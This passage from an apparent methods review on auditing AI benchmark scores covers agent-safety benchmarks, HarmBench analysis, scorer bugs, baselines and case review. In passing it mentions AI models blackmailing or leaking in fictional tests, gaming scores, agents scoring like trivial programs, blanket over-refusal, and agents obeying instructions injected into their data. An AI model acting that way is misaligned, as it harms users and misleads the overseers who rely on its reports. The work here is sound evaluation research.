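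The third benchmark, InjecAgent, tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads. Each of the three had a different leader:

| Model | R-Judge specificity | InjecAgent robustness | AgentHarm safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

This disagreement doesn't make any of the benchmarks faulty, because they test different behaviours. But a developer who picked one of them and called the result "agent safety" would be choosing the winner by choosing the benchmark. (The fourth benchmark, AgentDojo, had results for only five models.)

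Llama-3.1-8B's InjecAgent score also depends on the rule that only valid outputs count. The model produced 116 valid outputs in 300 tests. Its robustness on those is 32%, but it would be 12% across all 300 tests if every invalid output counted as a successful attack, and 74% if every one counted as safe.

Audits of what a benchmark measures can go wrong when they cover few models. Across seven models, R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested that models good at one were bad at the other. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

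More capable models were also not consistently safer in their data. Capability correlated at 0.60 with success on ordinary customer-service tasks. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 across 21 models and −0.16 after the panel grew to 40, and the intervals for both negative correlations include zero.

### Several traits in one HarmBench score

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether scores on HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard, measure a single trait, "harmful refusal", which is a model's tendency to refuse dangerous or policy-violating prompts. Four of the leaderboard's datasets looked suitable, but three had average pass rates between 92% and 94%, which left too little variation to analyse. The average pass rate on the fourth, HarmBench, was 67%.

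The analysis covered 81 models and 398 HarmBench items. Of the items, 199 are direct harmful requests, 99 are harmful requests placed in a longer scenario, and 100 are requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

Stewart and colleagues used *item response theory*, which psychologists developed for human tests. In its basic form, the probability that model $i$ passes item $j$ is

$$P(Y_{ij}=1) = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big)$$

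Here $\theta_i$ is model $i$'s level of the trait, $b_j$ is item $j$'s difficulty, $a_j$ is how sharply the item separates models with different levels of the trait, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic curve. If a single trait produces the responses, one value of $\theta$ per model should predict them about as well as several would.

To test this, they hid a fifth of the responses, fitted statistical models to the rest, and scored the predictions by log-loss. A lower log-loss means better predictions, and it can be converted into the typical probability that the models assigned to the actual outcomes.

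| Statistical model | Log-loss on hidden responses | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| One trait, items differ only in difficulty | 0.330 | 72% |
| One trait, items also differ in sharpness | 0.470 | 63% |
| One trait, with a minimum chance of passing each item | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three traits, one for each type of item | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven traits, one for each harm topic | 0.255 | 77% |

Stewart and colleagues also fitted models with two to ten traits and no preset grouping of items. These models had log-losses of about 0.28, far below the 0.470 of the comparable one-trait model. But the 0.470 is a suspect baseline, because the reported fit statistics imply that the one-trait model fit even the training data less well than the simpler model in the first row, which is a special case of it. This points to a problem in the fitting. The better comparison is between 0.322 and 0.258, where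 the advantage is smaller but appeared in all five random splits of the data.

Most of the mismatch seems to come from the copyright items. Models' estimated levels on direct requests correlated at 0.79 with their levels on requests in scenarios, while their levels on copyright items correlated at 0.45 with direct requests and 0.60 with requests in scenarios. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on what it memorised in training, though they did not test this.

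Copyright items make up about a quarter of the benchmark. Suppose one model passes 90% of the other items and 40% of the copyright items, and a second passes 75% and 85%, respectively. Both score 77.5%, even though the second complies with 2.5 times as many of the dangerous requests.

Without the copyright items, using separate traits for direct requests and scenarios lowered the log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278, which means the typical probability given to the observed outcome rose from 75% to 76%. The one-trait model in this comparison is also the kind that fitted badly before. So there is good evidence that the copyright items measure something else, but much weaker evidence that the rest of HarmBench measures more than one trait.

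A second test compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. If the score measures one trait, two models with the same level of it should be equally likely to pass a given item, whoever built them. When Stewart and colleagues matched models on the overall trait, 13 items still showed a difference between developers. When they matched within each type of item, only one did. This would be expected if the overall score mixes several traits. But matching within a type uses the same items being tested, so it can also hide real differences between the developers.

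These results apply to HELM's version of HarmBench, in which two language models grade the replies. Here a reply passed only if both models gave it a perfect mark. A different scorer could produce a different pattern.

### Finding a defect and getting the whole answer right

When a language model checks other systems, its score may cover only part of that work. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (Xue, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5 on finding rule violations in trading records and tool-use logs. Each of the 100 cases had three versions, with no defects, one defect or two. In one trading case, the rules cap each holding at 35% of the portfolio, and the one-defect version approves a holding of 56%. The two-defect version also changes the intended holding to 28%, which breaks a second rule because the approved holding now differs from the intended one with no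 record of the change.

*Target recall* measures whether the checker reports a specified defect. *Exact-set accuracy* measures whether it reports every defect present and no others. Each row of the table covers 100 tasks.

| Result | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| One defect: reported it | 92 | 78 |
| One defect: exact set | 7 | 46 |
| Two defects: reported both | 78 | 23 |
| Two defects: exact set | 21 | 7 |
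| No defects: reported at least one | 98 | 45 |
| No defects: exact set (no findings) | 1 | 55 |

DeepSeek clearly scores better on target recall, but it reported a defect in nearly every clean record, and only about 15% of its findings were correct, compared with about 20% for GLM-5. Over all 300 tasks, DeepSeek gave the exact set 29 times and GLM-5 gave it 108 times. A checker that reported every possible violation at every step would have perfect target recall, much as a program that always answers "unsafe" has perfect recall on R-Judge.

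Which checker is better also depends on how many defects each record contains. DeepSeek gave exact answers more often than GLM-5 when there were two defects, and less often when there was one or none. At these rates, DeepSeek would give more exact answers overall only if nearly three-quarters or more of the records contained two defects.

Target recall is the right measure if missing a defect would have very serious consequences and a person will check every finding anyway. Even then, DeepSeek's findings would do little to help that person decide which records to examine first.

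An earlier version of the test had a different fault. Some records broke two rules, but the answer key listed only one, so a checker lost marks for correctly reporting the other. Xue first attributed the low scores on these records to a preference for a different interpretation of the same step. Correcting the key removed the penalty, but the checkers had still missed many of the listed violations. The new results cover two checkers and one way of combining defects, so the rates may not hold elsewhere.

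### How common weak links are

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, looking for scores that only weakly supported the claims based on them. About 78% of the papers defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but 48% of those definitions concerned contested ideas such as "harmlessness". In 61% of cases the phenomenon had several parts, which the reviewers recommend measuring separately.

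Only 53% of the papers gave evidence for construct validity, meaning that the score supports the claim based on it. About 35% compared the benchmark with others for similar phenomena, and 16% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

These figures describe what researchers reported, not how many benchmarks measure the wrong trait, because researchers can leave a valid benchmark undefended or defend a poor one at length. The coding also required judgment. On 46 papers that two people reviewed, their average agreement beyond chance was 0.52, where 1 is perfect. The review leaves out tests that AI companies release without peer review, which may be better or worse.

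### Compass and certificate

A score that mixes several traits can still be useful. *Compass and certificate*, an essay by Koyejo from a Stanford laboratory, distinguishes two uses of a benchmark. Developers can use it as a compass to check whether they are moving in the right direction, which requires only that better systems tend to score higher. Other people can use it as a certificate that a system is good enough to trust, but then the level of the score has to mean something.

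A score can help people choose between models even if it doesn't accurately predict how well each model will perform. Koyejo's main example is a 2019 study by Recht and colleagues, who built a new test set for ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark. The models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their order stayed almost the same. A developer could therefore have used the old test to choose a good model, but a customer who expected the old accuracy would have been disappointed.

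HarmBench could serve as a general guide for developers, and Stewart and colleagues accept that a composite score can rank models on overall safety. Such a ranking includes a judgment about how much copyright should count, but a developer may be content with that and can check the separate results whenever the total changes.

The ImageNet result does not show that every benchmark ranks models reliably. The new test used the same task as the old one, so it could not reveal whether that task measured the wrong trait. Koyejo warns that training aimed at a benchmark, or models gaming its scoring, can also change the ranking. A developer could raise a model's R-Judge F1 by making it call more records unsafe, and tuning a checker for target recall could make it report defects everywhere. In both cases the score would improve while the trait it names stayed the same or got worse.

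Who a misleading score harms depends on how it is used. A developer who uses it to guide development usually loses time and computing power. If it leads to the approval of a system that isn't ready, the harm usually falls on users who had no say in the measurement. A company that doubts a benchmark can run a pilot before committing itself, but a regulator often can't, and developers will optimise for whatever threshold the regulator sets.

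Certificates exist in narrow fields such as aviation and medical devices. Koyejo argues that nobody yet has a general certificate for open-ended AI systems, because it would have to predict how a system behaves where people use it.

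## Checks that can be run on the numbers

Before anyone uses a score as a certificate, an auditor can check whether it measures the object of the audit. Most of the checks need only the scoring code and responses that the auditor already has. A sensible order is:

1. Write the claim as a quantity.
2. Run simulated models with known behaviour through the scoring code.
3. Score a baseline that should fail.
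4. Break the score down by condition, group and prompt family.
5. Change the label and inclusion rules while keeping the responses fixed.

Writing the claim down takes almost no effort, and every later check depends on it. "The model has not withdrawn from any topic" might become "no prompt family has a refusal rate above 50%", and "the cue has no effect on refusals" becomes $p_1 - p_0 = 0$. In the three-model example, where each model refuses 10 of 100 prompts, comparing either statement with the score of "10% overall" shows that the score is a different quantity. But the auditor may still write down the wrong quantity. For example, a contrast for prompts that mention a journalist won't reveal a reaction to prompts that mention a lawyer.

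### Simulated models and known answers

A simulated model is a short script whose behaviour the auditor chooses. Scripts that refuse in the same way as models A, B and C would all get an overall refusal rate of 10%, so the auditor would learn, before paying for any real responses, that the score can't tell them apart.

*Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) describes a test with five scripted agents. One gives ideal responses, one repeats the record it receives, one escalates everything, one reports harmless features as defects, and one accepts whatever the developer states. The metrics distinguished excessive caution, for example, by counting 12 unnecessary actions. The researchers wrote both the scripts and the rules for judging them, so the test checks the metrics and gives no evidence about real agents.

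A statistic can be checked the same way. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) simulated each headline statistic before measuring any model, once with no effect and once with an effect of known size. It replaced any statistic whose simulated values barely varied or whose pass mark could not be reached.

Simulation finds coding errors and scores that don't respond to the behaviour in question, but it can't find a behaviour that nobody thought to script. If the scripts produce labels instead of text, the simulation doesn't test the scorer either.

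A known answer to one question would have caught a serious error in an audit of synthetic survey respondents. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, correct their own earlier study, in which language models answered a 68-item workplace survey in the role of real people. Each model received the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees, and its answers were then scored for similarity to those of all 263 employees in the survey:

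$$\text{PSS} = 0.25D + 0.25C + 0.20R + 0.20M + 0.10G$$

$D$ compares the distribution of answers to each item, $C$ the correlations between items, $R$ the reliability of one scale, $M$ an indirect effect of attitudes on performance through engagement, and $G$ the differences between demographic groups. Each ranges from 0 to 1.

Thirteen of the items are *reverse-keyed*, meaning that agreeing with them expresses a negative attitude. One is "I usually resist new ideas", from a scale of attitudes to change. The data file stored the human answers to these items reversed, so that a high number always meant a positive attitude, but stored the models' answers unreversed. On a scale from 1 to 5, reversing turns $x$ into $6 - x$. People averaged 1.86 on the new-ideas item, which became 4.14. The model gpt-5.4-mini averaged 1.97, close to the original human average, but the code compared it with 4.14.

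Reversing the models' answers as well raised the scores of all 36 models in the corrected ranking, by a median of 0.093. The score of gpt-5.4-mini rose only from 0.714 to 0.743, and the model fell from first of 37 to tenth of 36. (One model had too few complete respondents for the new ranking.) MiniMax M3 took first place with 0.813. A difference in the runs used also had a small effect on gpt-5.4-mini's change in score. The published 0.714 included repeated runs, and the old scoring gives 0.703 on the single run that the new ranking uses.

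Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė made three other revisions:

- The original study compared the models with a Gaussian copula, a statistical model that reproduces the distribution of each item and the correlations between items. The code selected $D$ by matching several fields, one of which was empty for the copula. An empty value never matches itself, so the code found nothing and counted $D$ as zero. Including it raised the copula's score from 0.688 to 0.927. The copula had seemed slightly worse than the best language model, but now led by 0.114. When they fitted it only to people outside the 100 profiles, it scored 0.824, about level with MiniMax M3.
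- An index of acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, subtracted the average answer to reverse-keyed items from the average answer to the others. Someone who agrees with everything gets zero on this index, so it measured consistency instead. The new index averages the two means. With the reversal also corrected, gpt-5.4-mini's excess over people fell from 1.29 to 0.21 human standard deviations.
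- A test for indirect effects that are absent from the human data had pooled all the models, and three of its ten cases were invalid because one variable contained another. The old test found false effects in 3 of 10 cases. The new one finds them in 6 of 7 for gpt-5.4-mini alone.

Simple scripts would have exposed the first three of these four faults. A script that copied people's original answers would have scored badly on the reverse-keyed items. A perfect copy of the human data, used as a baseline, would have scored 0.75 instead of 1 because $D$ was missing. A respondent who agreed with everything would have got an acquiescence index of zero.

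Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė recommend checking one item with a known answer. That answer should come from a person or a script, since a model may misread the item. Microsoft-Decision-1 averaged 3.86 on "I usually resist new ideas", as if the statement were positive. Its answers to reverse-keyed items also matched the human data better before reverse-scoring than after.

### Baselines that should fail

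A program that lacks the trait should get a low score. If it does well, as the program that always answers "unsafe" does on R-Judge, a high score is not evidence of the trait.

τ-bench tests agents that handle customer requests by reading and changing a database. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. In one task, the agent should look up a ticket, find that it is non-refundable and deny the refund. The correct outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing also passes.

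Deliberately corrupting a successful record is a useful check to run alongside the idle agent, but it doesn't replace it. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test that corrupted one database entry in a successful τ-bench record. The scorer correctly lowered the result from 1 to 0, yet an empty record still passed 5 of the 115 retail tasks.

Trivial answers can also earn much of the score that agents are trained to raise. In one programming task in *Avalon-M1* (2026), a program that printed "error" for every input earned three-quarters as much as the best honest solution, and nearly a quarter of the 225 sessions finished with the same score as that trivial program. One remedy is to test automatically that every trivial program scores about zero. These tests should also cover empty output, because *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes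 a summarisation task that gave full marks to an agent that wrote no summary, even though the benchmark's own validity check had rejected the submission.

The obvious baselines for an audit of a cue are a model that refuses everything and one that answers everything. Both have a contrast of zero, so a contrast of zero is not evidence of good service.

Including a baseline that should succeed also helps. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė scored a second group of 100 real people against the first 100, the average score was 0.79, and the best language model got 0.84. At that sample size, the score can't rank the best models against people.

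A low score for a trivial program rules out only one way of scoring well without the right trait, so it doesn't establish that the score measures that trait.

### A driver that could not see other road users

NAVSIM is a benchmark for self-driving systems. Each system proposes a path through a recorded traffic scene, a simulator plays the scene forward, and the scorer checks collisions, progress and compliance with the road layout. In *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested it with two policies that get no information about other road users. One drives straight ahead, and the other follows the planned route on a map. Over 12,146 scenes, both outscored PDM-Closed, a planner that does account for other road users, and a replay of the human driver.

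| Policy | Original score | Score after replacing the unstable calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Blind, straight ahead | 79.6 | 13.3 |
| Blind, follows the route | 79.2 | 45.1 |
| Human replay | 74.0 | 88.9 |
| PDM-Closed | 67.1 | 86.2 |

A blind policy's win doesn't reveal its cause, so Wei and colleagues worked through four questions in order:

1. *Can a blind policy win?* Yes. The policy that drives straight ahead beat the human replay by 5.6 points (95% interval 4.8 to 6.6).
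2. *Does the scorer take other road users into account?* Yes. Paths that stopped to avoid a collision got better collision results, which rules out the simple explanation that the scorer never received the other vehicles.
3. *Does a failure by the human reference overwrite the policy's own failure?* Yes, on a large scale. NAVSIM forgives a policy for failing a check that the recorded human driver also fails. For the policy that drives straight ahead, this turned failures into passes in at least 99.9% of evaluations on three checks of road area, direction and lane keeping, but in fewer than 3% on collisions and near-collisions.
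4. *Does the win depend on a failure in a calculation that the policy and the reference share?* Yes. Both paths go through the same step, which reconstructs the vehicle's speed. In one case it returned −491 metres per second when the accurate answer was about 12.5. Errors like this sent the simulated vehicles kilometres off the road.

In symbols, let $m_j$ be the policy's result on check $j$, with 0 for a failure. The forgiven result is

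$$\tilde{m}_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the human reference fails check } j \\ m_j & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the shared calculation makes the reference fail almost everywhere, $\tilde{m}_j$ is almost always 1, whatever the policy does.

The blind policy, which drives straight ahead, won only when the faulty calculation and the forgiveness rule were both in place. With only forgiveness turned off, the human replay, PDM-Closed and the blind policy all scored almost zero. With forgiveness still on and only the numerical solver replaced, the human replay scored 62.8 on 450 scenes and the blind policy scored 43.9.

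The calculation returned the wrong speed, so the trigger was scorer error rather than a score-object mismatch. Wei and colleagues found the error in one version of NAVSIM with particular software libraries. Published evaluations rarely list those libraries, so nobody knows how many reported results the error affected. Ranking blind policies last is also only a minimum requirement for a score of defensive driving.

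### Breaking the score down

If a model refuses each prompt independently with probability $p$, the refusal rates of families with $n$ prompts should have a variance of

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n} = \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{10} = 0.009$$

in the three-model example. Model B has one family at 100% and nine at 0%. The mean squared distance of these rates from 10% is

$$\frac{(1-0.1)^2 + 9\,(0-0.1)^2}{10} = 0.09$$

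or ten times the expected variance. If B's ten refusals had fallen on the 100 prompts at random, they would all have landed in one family less than once in a trillion tries.

| Model | Overall refusal rate | Variance between families | Refusal rate with the cue minus rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0 | 0 points |
| B | 10% | 0.09 | 0 points |
| C | 10% | 0 | 100 points |

Model C passes a test for excess variance because the cue is spread evenly across families. A variance of zero is unusual, since ten random refusals would land one in each family only about once in 1,700 tries. A test for unusually even rates would flag C, but it would also flag A, so only the breakdown by cue separates them.

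Real prompts differ in how readily they provoke a refusal, so the simple formula may not apply. Shuffling labels within matched groups avoids this. Guey and colleagues used it to test whether their eight models really differed in how often they ended abusive conversations. The variance between the models' rates was about 0.032, compared with an expected value of about 0.003 if all eight had shared one rate and replied independently. They shuffled the model names within each combination of script, language and repetition, so a script that provoked every model could not create a difference between them. None of 100,000 shuffles gave a variance as large as the observed one. They also left out each script in turn, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still had the highest rate every time, between 45% and 57%.

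A breakdown leaves few responses in each cell. If a model refuses none of $n$ prompts, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions, is

$$\frac{z^2}{n+z^2}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

If a model refuses none of the 10 prompts in a family, the upper bound on its refusal rate is about 28%, so an auditor can't rule out that it would refuse a quarter of such prompts. Bringing the bound below 10% takes 35 prompts without a refusal, and bringing it below 5% takes 73. A model that refuses every prompt is easier to detect, because 10 refusals out of 10 give a lower bound of about 72%.

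Checking many prompt families also produces false alarms. A model with a true refusal rate of 10% will refuse at least four of ten prompts in a given family about 1.3% of the time. But the chance that this happens in at least one family is 12% with ten families and 72% with a hundred. One way to limit false alarms is to test the variance first, which takes a single test, and look for the responsible family only if the variance is too high.

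Another check is the Holm correction, which adjusts p-values for the number of tests run. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. In ten comparisons between newer and older language models, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found a smallest p-value of about 0.01, which the correction raised to 0.14. Choosing the top model from a long list also makes a chance result more likely. MiniMax M3 had the highest of 47 noisy scores, so luck probably helped it, and 12 other models were within the margin of error.

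### Changing the rules while the responses stay fixed

An auditor who has stored the raw responses can rescore them under another reasonable scoring rule. If the conclusion changes, it depends on the scoring rule as well as the model.

*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives an extreme example from a benchmark of 406 questions on Indian financial regulation. The paper scored the same answers from twelve models by exact text match and by a language model judge. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.27, so doing well under one rule was no sign of doing well under the other. One model's score didn't change, but it fell eight places because others rose. Under a third rule, the judge could overturn exact-match failures but not passes. The model that had come last then tied for first, because the judge accepted 93.9% of the answers that exact matching had rejected.

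The scoring rule also includes how a model's output is converted into an answer. Some of the models that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested return a probability for each point of the survey scale. For one of them, Jev 1.13, rounding the average answer gave a score of 0.681, which would rank 27th among the 47 text-generating models. Taking the most probable answer instead gave 0.786, which would rank fifth. Most of the gain came from $M$, the noisiest component. Auditors should choose the conversion before seeing the scores, because otherwise they can choose the result.

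Some conclusions stay the same when the labelling rule changes. Guey and colleagues relabelled replies from hard disengagement to soft withdrawal if the judges had also found an offer of further help. This reduced the count of hard disengagements in the final turn from 67 to 62, but the test for differences between models gave the same result.

Small details are worth checking in the same way, such as the curly apostrophes that Kashif and colleagues found in some refusals. They also removed a line naming the model behind each response from the judges' instructions. After this change, the bias ratio on completed answers in the first prompt set rose from 2.38 to 2.63 for the Llama judge and fell from 4.96 to 4.15 for the Mistral judge, but both judges still showed a large difference between the groups.

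In the three-model example, a rule that drops refusals would leave 90 ordinary answers from each model and hide all three patterns. Comparing that result with one that includes refusals would reveal the problem. But the comparison can't detect an error that all the rules share, and when the rules disagree, it doesn't show which is right.

### Subtracting the effect of format

Auditors sometimes suspect that a score depends on format, for example that a judge prefers longer answers. A common remedy is *residualization*. The auditor fits a regression that predicts the score $s(x)$ from surface features $\phi(x)$, such as length, and subtracts the prediction:

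$$s_{\text{adj}}(x) = s(x) - \hat{g}(\phi(x))$$

To avoid fitting the noise in a response, the regression for each response uses only the others in separate parts of the data.

Weon and Kang (2026), in *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, point out that "the adjusted score is better" can mean three things:

- The adjustment has reduced the effect of a particular surface feature.
- The adjusted score agrees better with the correct labels on a stated set of cases.
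- The adjusted score works better in use, for instance for ranking answers.

Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others.

To test the effect of a surface feature, the auditor needs pairs of answers that differ only in that feature. Weon and Kang used correct and buggy solutions to 353 programming problems. Each solution had one version with comments and one without, and they ran the code to confirm that comments didn't change whether it passed its tests. A reward model, which scores answers by how much people would like them, gave the commented code higher scores.

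| Effect on the reward | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Adding comments to correct code | +0.083 | −0.041 |
| Adding comments to buggy code | +0.154 | +0.035 |
| Correct instead of buggy, without comments | +0.158 | +0.160 |
| Correct instead of buggy, with comments | +0.087 | +0.084 |

After the adjustment, the intervals for both effects of comments included zero, and the advantage of correct code hardly changed. The share of pairs in which the reward model scored plain correct code higher than commented buggy code rose from 50.7%, about chance, to 58.6%.

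But correcting for length alone made the effect of these comments much larger (+0.62 on correct code and +0.68 on buggy code). The reward model scored code higher when it had explanatory comments but lower when it had a single bare comment line, and no correction based only on length can capture that difference. The fuller adjustment also did not work reliably on new styles of edit. Of the three styles Weon and Kang tried, it overcorrected one, reduced the effect of another and increased the effect of the third.

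Agreement with the labels depends on which cases the auditor examines. On SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, the audited score rates how well a sentence answers a question. Weon and Kang measured its agreement with the labels by AUC, the probability that a correct sentence gets a higher score than an incorrect one. The adjustment raised the AUC from 0.706 to 0.882 among sentences that a predictor using only surface features had misclassified, but lowered it from 0.932 to 0.836 across all sentences.

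The score also became less useful. Among questions with at least one misclassified sentence, a measure of how near the top each question's correct sentence ranked fell from 0.876 to 0.824.

The gain on misclassified sentences is weaker evidence than it looks, because the surface features determine both which sentences count as misclassified and which part of the score the adjustment removes. In one simulation, the score didn't depend directly on the surface feature, yet the adjustment still raised the AUC on the misclassified cases from 0.903 to 0.987, while the AUC on all cases fell from 0.973 to 0.748.

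The adjustment does the most damage when format and quality are correlated. Weon and Kang selected solutions so that correct ones always had comments and buggy ones never did. Three language models acting as judges still recognised correct code as well as before, but subtracting the effect of format lowered their success rate on pairs of solutions by 27 to 33 percentage points. The adjustment failed preliminary checks in this experiment, but an equally harmful one passed them all in a simulation. Weon and Kang therefore recommend reporting any gain on selected cases alongside the change across all cases, and never replacing the original score with the adjusted one.

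## Reading selected cases

Numerical checks can show that a score is faulty without showing why. The curly apostrophes that hid refusals from a filter, for example, are easy to see in a response but invisible in an average. In *targeted case review*, an auditor reads individual responses chosen because they could show that the score does not mean what people take it to mean. A thorough review has six steps:

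1. State what would contradict the claim.
2. Select the cases most likely to contain it: the highest and lowest scores, responses on which two scorers disagree, responses that the inclusion rule drops, and groups with unusual results.
3. Add ordinary cases as controls, matched to the selected ones where possible.
4. Read each case and record a judgment before seeing its score.
5. Trace how each response contributed to the published number, including the text the scorer extracted, the label, and whether the response entered the denominator.
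6. If there is a fault, correct the rule and rescore every response.

Suppose an auditor wants to check the claim that model C, in the three-model example, refuses prompts at random. A feature that the refused prompts share and the answered ones lack would contradict it. The auditor reads C's ten refusals, along with one answered prompt from each family as a control. All ten refused prompts mention that the user is a journalist, and none of the controls do. Without the controls, the auditor couldn't rule out that every prompt mentions it.

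A reader who knows that the scorer called a reply a refusal may start to see one, so it helps to hide the score. Crayton gave the raters each response but not the automatic label or the hypothesis under test. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (Bronder, 2026), a language model coded shuffled transcripts with neutral file names and recorded its judgments before it learned which experimental condition each came from. Hiding the labels reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, because a reader may still guess the condition from the text.

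### How much selection helps

If a share $q$ of the cases contain a pattern, the chance that at least one of $n$ randomly chosen cases contains it is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

An auditor who reads 50 random responses has a 39.5% chance of finding a pattern that occurs in 1% of all responses. If every occurrence falls in one group that makes up 5% of the responses, the pattern occurs in 20% of that group, and an auditor who reads 50 random responses from the group would miss it only about once in 70,000 tries. For a 95% chance of finding the pattern, the auditor would need to read 299 random responses from the full set, or 14 from the group.

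An auditor who picks the wrong group will find nothing, however many cases it contains. To guard against this, the auditor can split the fifty cases between the suspicious group and a random sample. Reading 25 cases from the suspicious group still gives a 99.6% chance of finding the pattern, and reading 25 random cases gives a 22% chance of finding another, unsuspected pattern that occurs in 1% of cases.

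### What selection costs

A selected sample does not show how common a fault is. In the example, the pattern occurs in 20% of the selected group but only 1% of all responses.

An auditor who knows the size of each group can combine the results to estimate the overall rate, but the estimate may be very uncertain. Suppose the suspicious group makes up 5% of all cases, and the auditor finds the pattern in 10 of 50 cases from that group and in none of 50 from the rest. The best estimate of the overall rate is 1%. But the 95% upper bound for the rest is about 7%, so the overall rate could be nearly 8%.

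Selection also changes how accurate a scorer appears. Let $\pi$ be the share of reviewed responses that truly show some behaviour, and let $Se$ and $Sp$ be the scorer's sensitivity and specificity. The scorer's precision, also called its positive predictive value, is then

$$PPV = \frac{Se\,\pi}{Se\,\pi + (1-Sp)(1-\pi)}$$

If an auditor assembles 1,000 responses, half of which show the behaviour, a scorer with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 flags 450 of them correctly and 50 wrongly, a precision of 90%. If only 5% of ordinary responses show the behaviour, the same scorer flags 45 out of 1,000 correctly and 95 wrongly, a precision of 32%.

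The distortion can also go the other way, as it did in Crayton's two samples. In the sample chosen to include many difficult responses, the main rater agreed with 68% of the scorer's flags, compared with 87% in the balanced sample. For the neutral prompt alone, the figures were 67% and 96%. Unsupported claims were less common in the difficult sample (31% against 43%), but by the formula, that difference alone would have lowered precision only to about 80%. The scorer also did worse on the difficult responses, where it caught 66% of the unsupported claims, compared with 97% in the balanced sample. The formula can't correct for that, because it assumes the same sensitivity and specificity in both samples.

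Crayton therefore advises researchers to keep the search for failures separate from the sample they use to estimate how often failures occur. The figures for individual prompts are too uncertain to show which prompts the selection affected most.

### Six faults in one study

Controls and case reading find different faults, as one study illustrates. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned several open models to reason in Greek and compared them with the original models. Under the heading "Six ways our instruments lied", they describe six measurement faults, four of which had produced findings that they believed and wrote up before withdrawing them.

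The largest artefact came from reading the wrong part of the answer. Each prompt asked the model to finish with a line like "The answer is B", but the scorer searched the whole response and took the last option mentioned. If a model answered B and then explained why A and C were wrong, the scorer recorded C. This penalised models that gave long explanations, and on one test it produced a false advantage of 29.8 points for the fine-tuned model. Kirouane and Petrocheilos report that scoring the requested line first removed the artefact, but they don't give the difference that remained.

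| Fault | Effect on the results | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer took the last option mentioned | Favoured the fine-tuned model by 29.8 points on one test | Scoring the requested answer line first |
| Gap depended on long-form answers | Fine-tuned models seemed 3.0 points worse at commonsense questions | Asking for only a letter, which gave a 1.7-point lead instead |
| Test questions overlapped with training data | Affected 175 of 450 logic questions, and removing them moved scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points | Searching for shared 13-word sequences |
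| The same model translated test questions and wrote training data | Original model scored 4.9 points lower on machine translations than on human ones, while fine-tuned models scored 1.1 to 2.8 points higher | 250 questions translated by people |
| Scorer misread Greek numbers | Marked 5 correct answers wrong out of 1,100 | Rereading the scorer's code |
| A default setting turned reasoning off | Only 1.1% of replies lacked the answer line, instead of 24% | Repeating a measurement with a known result |

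A reader can see three of these faults in a single response if the scorer's result is shown with it. In the first, the scorer recorded C where the answer line gives B. In the second, a file of reasoning runs contains no reasoning. In the third, the scorer read 114.200 as 114.2 because it didn't account for the Greek use of a full stop to separate thousands. Any reader who knows that convention would notice the error in one affected answer, but a random sample of fifty of the 1,100 cases would include at least one of the five affected answers only about 21% of the time. Selecting the answers that contain a full stop and were marked wrong would find all five.

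No single response could have revealed the translation problem. The machine-translated questions were new to every model, but the fine-tuned models had learned from text in the same translator's style. Only the comparison with human translations showed that this gave them an advantage. The apparent commonsense deficit also looked convincing case by case, because it appeared in all 12 fine-tuned models. Its reversal is weak evidence that fine-tuning improved commonsense, since 1.7 points on 300 questions is about five answers, but it does show that the deficit depended on how the researchers asked the questions.

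Another error affected a test of Greek grammar. The software that split up one model's output left a stray formatting marker in front of its answers, and a language model judge marked otherwise correct answers as wrong because of it. After the fix, the apparent loss from fine-tuning became a gain, from 32 correct answers of 57 to 40 of 58. Reading a few of the failed answers is a quick way to find an error like this.

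### Two questions about the same policy

The answer key can be wrong as well as the scorer, and a matched control helps show where. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) audited nine public benchmarks that test whether a model can apply written rules to a case.

ConditionalQA contains questions about policy documents, and the model has to state any conditions on its answers. Two of the questions, dev-284 and dev-242, are about the same worker, Lucy, whose employer has arranged a meeting about her grievance. Under the policy, a colleague or a trade union representative can accompany her. A family member or a Citizens Advice worker may also be able to, depending on the employer's HR procedure.

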